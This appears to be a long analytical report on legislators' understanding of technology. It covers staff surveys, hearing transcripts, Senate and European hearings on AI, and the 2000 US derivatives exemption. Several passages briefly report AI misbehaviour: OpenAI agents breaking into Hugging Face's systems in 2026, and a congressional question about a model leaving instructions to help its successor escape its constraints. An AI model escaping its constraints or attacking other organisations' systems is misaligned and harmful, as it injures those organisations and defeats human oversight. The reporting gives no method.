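Other recent Capitol Hill surveys asked about preferences and predictions. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57 per cent of the aides in one survey wanted a combination of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties. In Punchbowl News' April survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 11 per cent of respondents thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended. Making that forecast well requires knowledge of Congress but little knowledge of AI. No poll from late 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked members of a national legislature how well they understand AI.

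### What senior aides say about Congress

The longest series of staff surveys covers expertise in general. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that trains and advises congressional offices, emailed more than 1,900 aides between August and October 2016. Goldschmidt (2017), in *State of the Congress*, uses the answers of 184 senior aides, such as chiefs of staff and legislative directors, about 9.5 per cent of those invited. Only about 130 of them answered the questions about what their chamber needs to work well and how satisfied they were with it. These are the three results that bear most directly on knowledge:

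| Aspect of the chamber, 2016 | Very important | Very satisfied | Somewhat satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to high-quality, non-partisan expertise within the legislative branch | 81% | 24% | 44% | 19% |
| Staff knowledge, skills and abilities | 83% | 15% | 40% | 33% |
| Members' time and resources to understand and deliberate policy | 67% | 6% | 18% | 62% |

Of these aides, 68 per cent were satisfied with their access to experts, including 44 per cent who were somewhat satisfied. The Foundation stresses the 57-point gap between the share who called expertise "very important" and the share who were "very satisfied", which makes matters look worse than they are because it leaves out the somewhat satisfied. Only 24 per cent thought members had the time and resources to use what experts told them. If the aides were right, reducing the competing demands on members' time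 would have helped more than providing more reports and briefings.

Members have made the same complaint. In a 2011 survey of 25 representatives that Goldschmidt cites, half disagreed that they had the time and resources to accomplish their goals in Congress, and a third thought they spent too little time on legislation and policy. With so small a sample, the first share could be anywhere from about 30% to 70% in the whole House, so the survey supports the aides' view only weakly.

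High staff turnover helps explain the low rating for staff knowledge. Goldschmidt found that no position in a personal or committee office had a median tenure of more than four years, so at least half the people in each kind of job were fairly new to it. One House legislative director wrote that his boss, a first-term member, wanted experts on most issues but could not afford them.

The senior aides who gave these answers were judging a whole chamber, including their junior colleagues and their employers, so they had less reason to flatter themselves than people do in an ordinary self-assessment. They also had more reason to complain, because published evidence of a skills shortage helps a chief of staff who wants a larger budget.

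### Did satisfaction with expertise really rise?

The Foundation asked about expertise again in 2022 and 2023. *State of the Congress 2022* (Goldschmidt, 2022) and *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) report the results. The share of aides who were very satisfied was 24 per cent in 2016, 12 per cent in 2022 and 32 per cent in 2023, but the respondents and the method changed over that period.

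| Survey | Respondents | How the Foundation found them | Subject of the question | Very satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2016 | About 130 | Emails to senior aides in members' personal offices | The aide's own chamber | 24% |
| Early 2022 | 128 | Nominations by its contacts, nearly 400 names in all | Congress as a whole | 12% |
| Autumn 2023 | 138 | Emails to about 2,700 senior aides, plus earlier nominees | Congress as a whole | 32% |

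The later reports also leave out everyone who answered "neutral" or "don't know" before working out the percentages, which the 2016 report does not. In 2016, those two answers made up 13 per cent of the total. Removing them gives a comparable figure:

24 / (24 + 44 + 14 + 5) = 24 / 87 ≈ 28 per cent

On the same basis, the figures for the three surveys are 28, 12 and 32 per cent. The difference between 28 and 32 is well within sampling error, which suggests that aides were about as satisfied with their access to expertise in 2023 as they had been seven years earlier. The last two surveys alone would give the impression that access had improved dramatically.

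The 2022 result differs from the others, and its respondents were the least typical. The Foundation had asked its contacts to name staff who had an "institutional mindset" and the respect of their peers, and it called those who took part "Congressional Exemplars". Two-thirds had worked in Congress for more than ten years, compared with 55 per cent of the 2023 group. People who care deeply about an institution and remember when it had more staff may be harder to satisfy. The Daily Herald's comment article *Want to fix Congress?* describes the 2022 and 2023 respondents as similar, which plays down the difference between recruiting people by nomination and recruiting them through a mass mailing with a 5 per cent response rate.

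Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 12 to 32 per cent. Even if only 96 and 97 people answered, the smallest numbers for any question in the two surveys, the gap is more than three times its standard error. But the calculation assumes random samples from the same population, so it cannot show whether Congress changed or a different mix of people replied.

The Foundation believes that Congress did improve. It credits the House's Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, which made 202 recommendations between 2019 and 2022, and the subcommittee that continued its work. The 2023 respondents were no more likely than the 2022 group to agree that Congress "functions as a democratic legislature should", which suggests that they were not simply more cheerful people. However, the House removed its Speaker in October 2023, during the survey, and that could have lowered even a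 cheerful group's ratings of Congress. Some real improvement is likely, but the series cannot show how much.

Aides' opinion of their colleagues' knowledge did not clearly improve either. In 2023, 54 per cent were satisfied with staff knowledge, skills and abilities. The 2016 figure, again excluding neutral and "don't know" answers, was about 62 per cent, but the fall could be due to chance. Workload remained heavy, and 81 per cent of the 2023 respondents said they felt overwhelmed by the demands of the job. In the 2022 survey, a House chief of staff wrote that most people there have "wide but shallow expertise".

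### Why self-ratings are weak evidence

Overconfidence is the best-documented problem. In 2011, far more British MPs said they were confident with numbers than could answer the coin question. Respondents to the Zambian National Assembly's survey may have been similarly overconfident about AI, since most said they understood the ethical considerations, but the survey also found misconceptions. Most respondents could still have understood the ethics if the misconceptions were about how AI works, or if the other respondents held most of them, so the survey is suggestive evidence of overconfidence at most.

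Modesty can lower politicians' ratings of their own knowledge. A politician talking to an interviewer may play down what they know to seem humble, or exaggerate it to avoid embarrassment. An anonymous online form reduces both temptations, and most of the AI surveys used one. But it can't remove the modesty that comes from knowing a subject well. An MP with a doctorate in machine learning could honestly say they don't understand AI's implications for society, because researchers in the field disagree about them.

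Hatz and colleagues asked the local officials what AI would do between 2025 and 2050. About a quarter answered "don't know" on international conflict and on the probability of a war between great powers. Because even experts find such forecasts difficult, as Hatz and colleagues point out, "don't know" may be the best-informed answer.

Ratings also depend on the decision a respondent has in mind. A council member might feel "adequately informed" to buy software that answers residents' questions, but not to set rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Two officials with the same knowledge could therefore give opposite answers that are both accurate.

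Self-ratings are also hard to compare over time because the subject changes. Suppose an official needed to know ten facts about AI in 2022 and knew three of them. A year later the official knows six, but chatbots have raised the number of relevant facts to 20, so the official still knows only 30 per cent of what the job requires. Officials' self-ratings could therefore stay flat between 2022 and 2023 even if they learned a great deal. The ratings could also stay flat if officials learned nothing and the new products made them less sure of what they already knew.

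Pollsters could solve much of this by asking legislators to rate their own knowledge and answer a factual question in the same survey. They might ask whether legislators feel able to judge a bill on access to encrypted messages, and then whether a company can read messages for which it holds no key. This would identify those who feel able to judge the bill but get the fact wrong, whom a self-rating alone would count as well informed. They would be the most important group because they have no reason to seek advice.

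### What self-ratings show about the demand for advice

Self-ratings are better evidence of whether people will look for help than of how much they know, because people who feel uninformed have a reason to look for help whether or not the feeling is accurate. In Zambia, 92 per cent of respondents called for continuous training in AI. The National Assembly then designed separate courses for MPs, administrative staff and IT specialists, and appointed enthusiastic members and staff to try out new tools and encourage their colleagues. Members of Canada's House of Commons have also asked for basic training, focused on the risks of AI tools and how to protect parliamentary information.

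Aides in Washington report the same need. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes staff who come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" but has given no further direction. These aides know they lack knowledge and are looking for someone to supply it. Whoever they ask first could have considerable influence on the bill, since the member has not yet decided what it should do.

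Saying yes to training in a survey takes no effort, so 92 per cent is probably an upper limit on how many would attend. Attendance is stronger evidence. The Inter-Parliamentary Union reports that more than two-thirds of staff in Austria's parliament have completed a basic course in digital literacy, including AI. But that figure does not include elected members, and the parliament encourages staff to attend by counting the course as professional development, an incentive that does not work on members.

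Several of the organisations that publicise these gaps also offer to fill them. Appraise is a network of AI policy professionals, the Congressional Management Foundation trains congressional staff, and Hammond's think tank runs a fellowship in AI policy for conservatives. Their interest is a reason to give more weight to results from academics such as Hatz and colleagues, who found much the same lack of confidence. The needs these organisations report may still be real, since people who train legislators are well placed to notice what legislators lack.

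Legislators who want to know more may disagree about who should teach them. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republican state legislators were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's own capacity and expertise in AI. The sample was small, but if the parties did not differ, a gap that wide would arise by chance in only about two of every thousand surveys. Members of both parties said they would listen to academics on specific AI questions, so they may agree more easily on consulting outside researchers than on creating a new public office.

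## What hearing transcripts show

Surveys cover only the legislators who agree to answer. Committee proceedings are mostly public, and they record what members said about a technology while they were considering how to regulate it. Much of the popular belief that legislators don't understand technology comes from a few such remarks, usually seen as short clips.

### Three famous exchanges

In June 2006 Ted Stevens, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that the internet was "not a big truck" but "a series of tubes". He was speaking at a committee markup of a telecommunications bill, not questioning a witness, and he opposed an amendment that would have stopped internet providers from charging websites for faster delivery. He said that tubes can fill up and that "an internet" his staff had sent on a Friday had not arrived until the following Tuesday.

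Stevens's metaphor was reasonable, since engineers call network links pipes, and data has to wait when a link is full. But his example was wrong, even apart from his using the wrong word for an email. Congestion rarely delays an email for more than seconds, so a mail server fault almost certainly caused the four-day delay. This weakened his argument, because he offered the late email as proof that heavy users were already slowing everyone else down. The mistake probably did not affect the vote. The amendment failed on an 11–11 tie, and all but one of the committee's Republicans voted against it, so party explains Stevens's vote at least as well as the email does.

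The best-known exchange of Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony was about how Facebook makes money. Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said there would always be a free version of the site. Senator Orrin Hatch, then 84, asked how the company could sustain a business model in which users don't pay. After a pause, Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." In the Associated Press report *Zuckerberg faces 'Grandpa' questions from lawmakers*, Anderson (2018) presented this as one of several answers that amounted to a crash course in "Facebook 101".

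Hatch had described the advertising model shortly before asking. Mediaite's *Orrin Hatch* (2018) reports that his office pointed this out the same afternoon, citing his earlier remark about people who claimed to be "shocked" that Facebook and Google share user data with advertisers. Hatch had also said that free websites "extract value in some other way", which he thought acceptable if they were open about it. His spokesman told Deseret News that reporters had missed this context. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog also argued that Hatch already knew the answer when he asked. The spokesman had reason to defend his employer, but the earlier remarks are on the record and show that Hatch had heard how Facebook makes money.

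At a House hearing in March 2023, Representative Richard Hudson asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, whether the app accesses a user's home Wi-Fi network. Chew looked puzzled and answered that it has to if the phone is using that network to reach the internet. Many viewers took the clumsy question as proof that Hudson did not know how phones work. Hudson then asked whether the app could reach other devices on the same network, and Chew said he believed the answer was no but would have to check. This second question was a sensible one about security, because phone apps can search a home network for televisions or speakers. Since 2020, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask the user's permission first.

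### What a question can reveal

A basic question is weak evidence of ignorance, because members often ask for facts they already know, to get a company's answer on the record or to set up the next question. Wrong statements, like the one about the email, are better evidence, and so are admissions of ignorance, like those some members made in the debate on the Stop Online Piracy Act.

A specific, correct question shows that someone in the office understood the subject, but not necessarily the member who read it out. Aides write many of the questions, and some offices now prepare them with chatbots. The same doubt applies to Hatch's earlier remarks, which may have come from a prepared text. Follow-up questions are more revealing because nobody can script them fully. Anderson wrote that senators often did not seem to know how to respond when Zuckerberg talked about algorithms and AI. But dozens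 of members had only four or five minutes each, so even those who understood an answer had little time to pursue it. Anderson also noted that some members held computer science degrees, and that some pressed Zuckerberg on how Facebook tracks people who don't use it.

Legislators can use the wrong word and still understand the issue. *Make No Mistake, Mark Zuckerberg's Appearance Fanned the Flames* (Pressman, 2018) noted that reporters could easily mock Senator Brian Schatz for talking about "email" on WhatsApp, a messaging service. But Schatz was asking a good question, whether what people write there influences the advertising they see. At the same hearing, three senators asked how property advertisers had used Facebook's filters to exclude people of colour, potentially in breach of federal law. They understood what the product did and which law applied, and they did not need to know how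 the filters worked.

Writing in Good Authority, the political scientist Jonathan Lewallen also defended the questioning. The answer to whether Facebook is a media company or a financial company helps determine which laws apply to it, though the question may sound naive. Lewallen still thought members' lack of knowledge was a real problem, and blamed it partly on their workload. The Senate Commerce Committee also covers aviation, fisheries and product safety. Of more than 1,000 hearings on cybersecurity since the mid-1960s, only about 10 per cent focused on privacy, because committees deal regularly with defence and intelligence agencies but seldom with anyone whose job is protecting personal data.

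Transcripts also omit a great deal, because members who feel lost can stay away or stay silent, and the majority party largely decides who testifies. In August 2026, House Democrats wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker could make that happen, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. They sent OpenAI written questions instead, including one about whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. That question is more precise than most in the famous clips, perhaps because its drafters had time to work on it and no audience to impress.

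Members who do speak are often addressing voters. After a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI in June 2026, the committee's Democrats published an account the same day. *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) opens with Senator Elizabeth Warren's statement that Congress "can no longer be a bystander". A line like that is written for the press release and doesn't show what Warren knows about AI chips.

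### Who supplies the analysis

A single clip is poor evidence of what a typical hearing is like, so political scientists have collected transcripts and witness lists in bulk. Ban, Park and You compiled the largest collection for *How Are Politicians Informed?*, covering 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. They sorted the witnesses into 18 types by employer. Federal agency officials made up 25 per cent, corporate witnesses 9 per cent, and research-based witnesses, from think tanks and universities, 8 per cent. Congress now hears about a fifth as many witnesses as it did at the peak in the late 1970s.

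To compare what these witnesses contribute, Ban and colleagues looked for analytical information, meaning statements about a policy that could be shown false. "A wider mesh will halve the number of dolphins caught" is analytical in this sense, and "our coast deserves better" is not. Nobody could read every transcript and classify each sentence, so they used certain words as a substitute:

1. They split the transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016 into separate statements and kept those made by witnesses.
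2. They built a list of keywords from a standard dictionary's category of words about thinking, from words that members often use when seeking information, and from similar word stems.
3. For each witness, they divided the number of keywords by the total number of words the witness spoke.
4. They compared types of witness using a regression that allowed for differences between committees, issues and Congresses.

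Agency officials and research-based witnesses had the highest proportions of keywords in their testimony, while private citizens and representatives of religious bodies had the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was 1.7 percentage points, or about 32 keywords in an average testimony of 1,923 words.

The ranking is plausible, but the measure is crude. It counts keywords, so a false claim about mesh sizes scores as highly as a true one. Some of the keywords also come from members' questions. Witnesses tend to repeat the words of a question when they answer it, so officials may score well partly because members ask them more factual questions. The score also reflects what witnesses told a committee, which may differ from what its members understood.

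The witness lists also show when committees want analysis. Ban and colleagues found that committees invite relatively more officials, researchers and corporations to hearings that are not about a particular bill. For hearings on a bill, they turn more to trade associations, unions and membership groups, who can say whom it would affect and who would oppose it. This makes political sense, but it means the witnesses best able to spot a technical mistake are less prominent once there is a bill to check.

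Party interests also affect which witnesses committees invite. When the House majority and the president belong to different parties, the share of agency officials falls by 2.6 percentage points and the share of research-based witnesses rises by two, from an average of about 9 per cent. The drop in officials is concentrated on the issues the president cares about most. Committees thus give up some of their best-informed witnesses when those witnesses work for a political opponent. Committees' resources matter too, because those that had relied most on the Office of Technology Assessment invited fewer research-based witnesses after it closed.

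Most hearings are more balanced than the clips suggest. In research that Lewallen describes in Good Authority, he and his colleagues studied more than 22,000 hearings since the 1970s and found that nearly 70 per cent included several perspectives and some analysis. However, an average over four decades could hide a decline, and members can sit through a balanced hearing without learning anything. They also found that hearings on policy problems and on how existing programmes work grew from about a third of the total in the 1970s to about three-quarters, leaving about a quarter for everything else, including proposed solutions. A committee that spends most of its hearings on problems may understand them well but still write a rule that doesn't work.

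### Grandstanding

Ju Yeon Park, who helped build the witness dataset, also created a grandstanding score, which measures how intensely a member's statements at a hearing convey a political message. Low-scoring statements are mostly procedural or requests for information.

*Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference paper by Ban, Park and You, uses the grandstanding score and a measure of analytical engagement to study how members questioned researchers in hearings from 1997 to 2018. Although committees invite researchers for their expertise, members of both parties grandstanded more when questioning them than when questioning other witnesses, especially if the researchers came from think tanks or the issue divided the parties. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less analytically, particularly with university researchers.

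A member can understand a study and still attack its author because voters at home distrust universities, so a high grandstanding score does not necessarily indicate ignorance. Ban and colleagues also found that members grandstand more towards researchers when they represent less educated constituents, which suggests that many are performing for voters. However, members from such districts may also have less education themselves, and the finding does not separate the two explanations.

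Democrats and Republicans word their questions somewhat differently. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, collected the transcripts of 16,130 hearings held over about 20 years and trained software to guess a questioner's party from the question alone. It was right 59 per cent of the time, eight points better than always guessing the more common party. In some committees it did little better than chance, and in others it was right more than 70 per cent of the time. Rudra and colleagues note that many questions are really accusations, such as "Isn't it true that your agency failed to act?" But the eight-point advantage is modest, and some of it must come from Democrats and Republicans sincerely wanting to know different things. The results are consistent with members mostly performing in some committees and mostly seeking information in others, so a researcher who wants to know what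 members understand should choose the committee carefully.

### Six Senate hearings on AI

Word counts cannot show which ideas about a technology members accept. For that, someone has to read the transcripts. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, did so for the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach marked passages of about three lines each, grouped them by theme and looked for beliefs that witnesses and senators shared. There were three:

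- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its tools might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. Two months later the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat.
- **AI is inevitable.** Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that the genie was out of the bottle.
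- **American AI serves American values.** Witnesses urged light regulation to protect innovation and the country's lead, and Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy".

Leach argues that industry spread these beliefs and that they made strict regulation seem pointless or un-American. In Leach's view, the senators' problem was that they had learned about AI from the companies they were supposed to oversee. The paper does not compare the effects of industry framing and ignorance, so it cannot establish that framing matters more, although readers could easily infer that it does.

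Even the weaker claim, that industry shaped what senators believed, has problems. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and at one point counts ten of sixteen, but the paper's own list has 21 names:

| Leach's description of the witness | Number |
|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 |
| Technology industry and academia or research | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
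| Other academics | 4 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Industry witnesses are a clear majority only if the count includes people who had left the industry, some of whom came to criticise it. The last hearing featured former insiders from OpenAI and Google. *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account of that hearing from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, concluded that the law should require outside testing of AI systems before and after release. An academic, Stuart Russell, made the most extravagant claim about benefits, valuing human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. He had also signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

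Another difficulty is that some senators voiced these ideas before the witnesses did. Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally used it at the third, in September. Coons spoke about Chinese and American values almost a year before Rijul Gupta, the head of an AI company, warned the subcommittee against China's approach. These senators cannot have picked up the ideas from that testimony. They may have heard them from industry in private, since Altman had also met lawmakers over dinner, or they may have got them from the news. A transcript cannot show which. The cancer example fits Leach's account better, because Altman spoke first and the caveat then disappeared.

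The senators' later behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the idea that industry had persuaded them not to regulate. Leach takes Blumenthal's remark that a pause was not "going to happen" as a sign that he had given up on slowing or shaping AI. Blumenthal was right about the pause, but in September 2023 he and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed that companies should need a licence to develop the most advanced models. Altman had suggested licensing that May. By May 2025, Altman and other executives were urging a different Senate committee to take a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Hawley did not adopt their position, and in 2026 he was calling for companies to pay for the damage their AI systems cause. Hawley is only one senator, and he disagrees with much of his party on AI, but Leach's account needs to explain cases like his.

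Leach's view of AI affects what counts as a misunderstanding. Leach writes that AI models copy their training material, that they "only predict" and do not learn, and that the technology will never live up to the industry's promises. Many AI researchers would reject this. Models learn by predicting text, but they can learn general methods this way and apply them to new problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which is hard to describe as copying. If Leach is wrong about what AI can do, some of the senators' supposed misunderstandings were reasonable expectations. Leach's objection that the senators repeated forecasts as established facts is stronger.

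Ignorance and industry influence are also hard to separate. A company's framing is most persuasive to people who can't check it, and those who believe they can't may not try. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress "a convenient narrative" that shifts accountability to the companies. If she is right, mocking legislators for their ignorance may make them more willing to defer to the companies.

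### Members of the European Parliament

Chiappetta (2023), in *Navigating the AI frontier*, was more critical of European legislators. The study coded by theme the statements of 24 members at two hearings, one on bias and one on data, held by the European Parliament's special committee on AI in autumn 2021. Chiappetta concluded that the members had a "limited" understanding of AI and that some thought it was sentient.

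The evidence that members believed AI was sentient consists of a few remarks that allow other readings. Gilles Lebreton asked whether AI could now create "its own selection criteria", so that some bias might be of artificial origin. That question describes fairly well a hiring system that learns from past decisions, which may start to favour certain postcodes although nobody told it to and does not need to be conscious to do so. Adriana Maldonado López was confident that AI systems could correct their own biases, which was too optimistic but does not amount to a belief in sentience. Two other members doubted that AI was a "self-sentient machine", and Chiappetta treats their doubts as a sign of confusion.

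Other statements in the same hearings show real knowledge. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques explained that unrepresentative data can bias a system, and that a system trained on representative data can still reproduce society's prejudices. Pilar del Castillo Vera said that a carefully tested system might still produce biased results in use. Pernando Barrena Arza cited an Austrian system that scored people by their job prospects and Dutch software that looked for benefit fraud mainly in poorer districts. Kosma Złotowski seemed less well informed, asking whether a decision based on objective, well-structured data could be discriminatory. Experts at the hearing explained that data and technology can both be biased.

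Chiappetta also criticises members for failing to define terms such as "fairness". But more knowledge might not have produced a definition. Statisticians have proved that when an outcome is more common in one group than another, a risk score generally cannot be equally reliable for both groups and also have the same error rates for both. Choosing between these standards is a political decision. Del Castillo Vera came close to this point in saying that members needed to decide what a fair outcome was and then find the right measure for each kind of system.

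Chiappetta acknowledges that party positions shape what members ask, so their questions are a poor guide to their personal beliefs. The members who spoke had also mostly chosen to work on AI, so the Parliament as a whole probably knew less. Judging by these transcripts, "uneven" describes the speakers' understanding better than "limited".

### Two hearings in 2026

The same legislature can look well or badly informed about AI depending on how a chair sets up the hearing. Two Senate hearings differed so much in topic and witnesses that few questions would have made sense at both. In March 2026, a Commerce subcommittee held "Less Hype, More Help", on how AI improves safety, productivity and health care. Hill Heat's *AI Safety, Productivity, and Health Care* (2026) lists executives from Siemens and the medical software company Rad AI among the witnesses. On 30 September, a Homeland Security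 subcommittee chaired by Hawley held "Rogue AI", on attacks by AI agents. Its witnesses were AI researchers, legal scholars and cybersecurity experts, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

The break-in at Hugging Face dominated the September hearing. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster, told senators that about a thousand agents had taken part and that companies that automated their research would have swarms hundreds of times larger. Hawley said that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to appear, so senators could not ask him how the break-in had happened.

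Hawley focused on who should pay for harm. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he asked why the law should not simply say, "if you break it, you pay for it", which he called a standard American doctrine. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) adds that he was preparing a bill to make companies liable. The slogan leaves out that American law usually makes people pay for accidents only if they were careless or sold a defective product. The law drops that condition for a few especially dangerous activities, such as blasting, and the hardest question is whether AI agents belong in that group. The answer depends on how far a careful developer can predict and control them. A senator can raise the question without technical training but needs reliable technical advice to answer it.

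Senators also split over whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. A British committee had discussed the same idea five months earlier, and its transcript shows members apparently changing their minds in public, which is rare. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) begins with the chair, Sarah Edwards, describing a global "frontier AI race" and asking where Britain stood in it. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, replied that calling it a race was part of the problem, because it distracted the country from uses of AI that would help its citizens and small businesses. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, agreed. Within minutes Edwards said, "We do not think we are in a race", and another member, Justin Madders, called the analogy unhelpful.

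This may have been politeness, and the two witnesses agreed with each other, so members heard no opposing case. Members also did not challenge a disputable claim. Hall told them that AI companies "cry wolf all the time" and that there was a "huge element of hype" in Anthropic's warning that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release. Hall conceded that the company was partly just being careful, but in their next six questions members did not ask how much of the warning was hype or how anyone could tell.

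## Financial law: derivatives before and after the 2008 crisis

In December 2000 the US Congress exempted most privately negotiated derivatives from regulation. In 2008 contracts of this kind brought the insurer American International Group (AIG) close to collapse, and the government committed more than $180 billion to rescue it. The record contains some evidence that members may not have understood what they were voting for, but it also shows that they followed the country's leading financial officials.

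### How a seller can owe more than it has

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or an interest rate. Firms use derivatives to protect themselves against changes in that price or rate, or to bet on them. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, which publish prices and collect deposits from both sides. Two parties can also negotiate a derivative privately, or "over the counter", without having to tell anyone else.

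A credit default swap is a derivative that works much like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. Suppose a company sells swaps on 100 bonds of $10 million each and charges 1 per cent a year. It collects $10 million a year and keeps a reserve of $20 million. If one bond defaults, the company pays the buyer $10 million and receives the bond, which is still worth perhaps $4 million, so it loses $6 million.

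With one default a year, the seller makes a profit of $4 million. If a fall in house prices causes 20 defaults in the first year, the seller loses $120 million and has only $30 million to cover it. The seller can run out of money even sooner, because many swaps require it to hand over collateral as the bonds lose value. If their price fell 10 per cent, the seller could be asked for about $100 million before any borrower had missed a payment.

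Brooksley Born writes in *Foreword* (2011) that AIG had sold $79 billion of swaps on risky mortgage securities, had set aside no capital because it believed it would never have to pay, and could not meet the demands for collateral.

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) in 2009 to explain the crisis. In *Securitization and Derivatives*, the FCIC describes two differences between credit default swaps and insurance. Insurance regulators require companies to hold reserves, but no regulator required this of swap sellers. And people can insure only their own cars, while anyone can buy a swap on a bond they don't own. If ten speculators buy swaps on the same bond, its default costs the sellers ten times as much as it would with one buyer.

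### The 1998 warning

Until the early 1990s, US law confined most derivatives trading to exchanges overseen by a federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The agency exempted many over-the-counter contracts in 1993, and a series of scandals and large losses followed. In 1994 Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, warned that a few dealers dominated the market and that the sudden failure of one could endanger the whole financial system.

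Born became the CFTC's chair in 1996. In May 1998 the agency published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a request for comments on whether the market needed more regulation. The same day, the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, *Joint Statement*, 1998). They then asked Congress to stop the agency temporarily from regulating these contracts. In testimony, the SEC called the CFTC's request for comments "particularly troubling", and Summers said it worried everyone with an interest in the market (*Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*).

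Part of their objection was a serious legal concern. The law still required futures to be traded on an exchange, so if a court decided that a swap was a future, the contract might be void. A company that had lost money on it could then refuse to pay. Even asking whether swaps were futures could unsettle contracts worth trillions of dollars. But Congress could have made the contracts enforceable without freeing the market from oversight. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, went beyond the legal objection and told Congress that, apart from supervision of the dealers themselves, regulating deals "privately negotiated by professionals is unnecessary".

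That July, Born warned the House Banking Committee that the proposed restriction would prevent the CFTC from acting in a market emergency (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998). She raised similar concerns before the Senate Agriculture Committee six days later. Unlike the poll questions on how banks create money, this issue openly divided the responsible authorities.

In September, Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund with less than $5 billion of capital, nearly defaulted on derivatives with a face value of $1.25 trillion. Face value greatly overstates what a fund can lose, since many contracts exchange only the difference between two interest rates. But the Federal Reserve Bank of New York considered a default dangerous enough that it organised a rescue by 14 of the fund's trading partners. Congress still passed the moratorium on CFTC regulation a few weeks later.

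### An hour in the House and a spending bill

The chairmen of the House and Senate agriculture committees, which oversee the CFTC, asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets for advice. Its members were the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. Legislators had heard the regulators argue in 1998, but by the time the group reported in November 1999, Born had left office. A U.S. Senate committee later held a hearing on the group's "unanimous findings".

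The House took up a bill based on this advice on 19 October 2000, under the fast procedure it uses for most bills. The Congressional Record's *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2000) shows that members began debating it at about six in the evening and passed it by 377 votes to 4 about an hour later. Two members put the size of the market at $90 trillion. Charles Stenholm, the senior Democrat on the Agriculture Committee, said he would have preferred more time to analyse such a technical bill, but after listening to regulators and industry he had decided that "expediency is more important than a careful analytical process".

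The final version received even less scrutiny. Its sponsor introduced it on 14 December, and the next day Congress passed a large spending bill that enacted it by reference, as Voteview's *106th Congress > House > Vote 1209* records. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* describes the spending bill as the last act of that Congress.

Senators could not amend the bill. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies* (2000), Robert Byrd complained that such packages contained many matters the Senate had never considered. He still voted for this one because he thought the year's budget was long overdue. Ted Stevens, who managed the bill, told colleagues that a copy was available in the cloakroom. The same day, the CFTC (2000), under its new chairman,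 welcomed the law as "a significant step forward".

### Did members know what they were exempting?

Many of the legislators who voted in December had probably not read the derivatives provisions. The same vote approved $108.9 billion of spending on labour, health and education, so a yes vote is almost no evidence of what a senator thought about swaps.

The October debate is better evidence, and several members who spoke understood the bill's main effect. Edward Markey, a Democrat, said it would let sophisticated institutions trade swaps "with little or no regulation". His colleague John Dingell said he was holding his nose, and warned that the bill did not fully guard against speculation that could put the markets at risk. Both voted for the bill. Its coverage of credit default swaps was also deliberate, since its list of what a contract could be based on included "credit risk".

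These members misjudged where the danger lay. Dingell supported the exemption for "sophisticated parties who have the means to protect themselves". Markey complained that an individual with $5 million could count as one. Other members worried about losing business to London. Under the bill, any company with more than $10 million in assets qualified, as did state-regulated insurers. AIG, the largest insurer in the country, easily met the test. Supporters and critics had argued about how to protect small investors, but the institutions that nearly failed in 2008 were among the biggest and most experienced.

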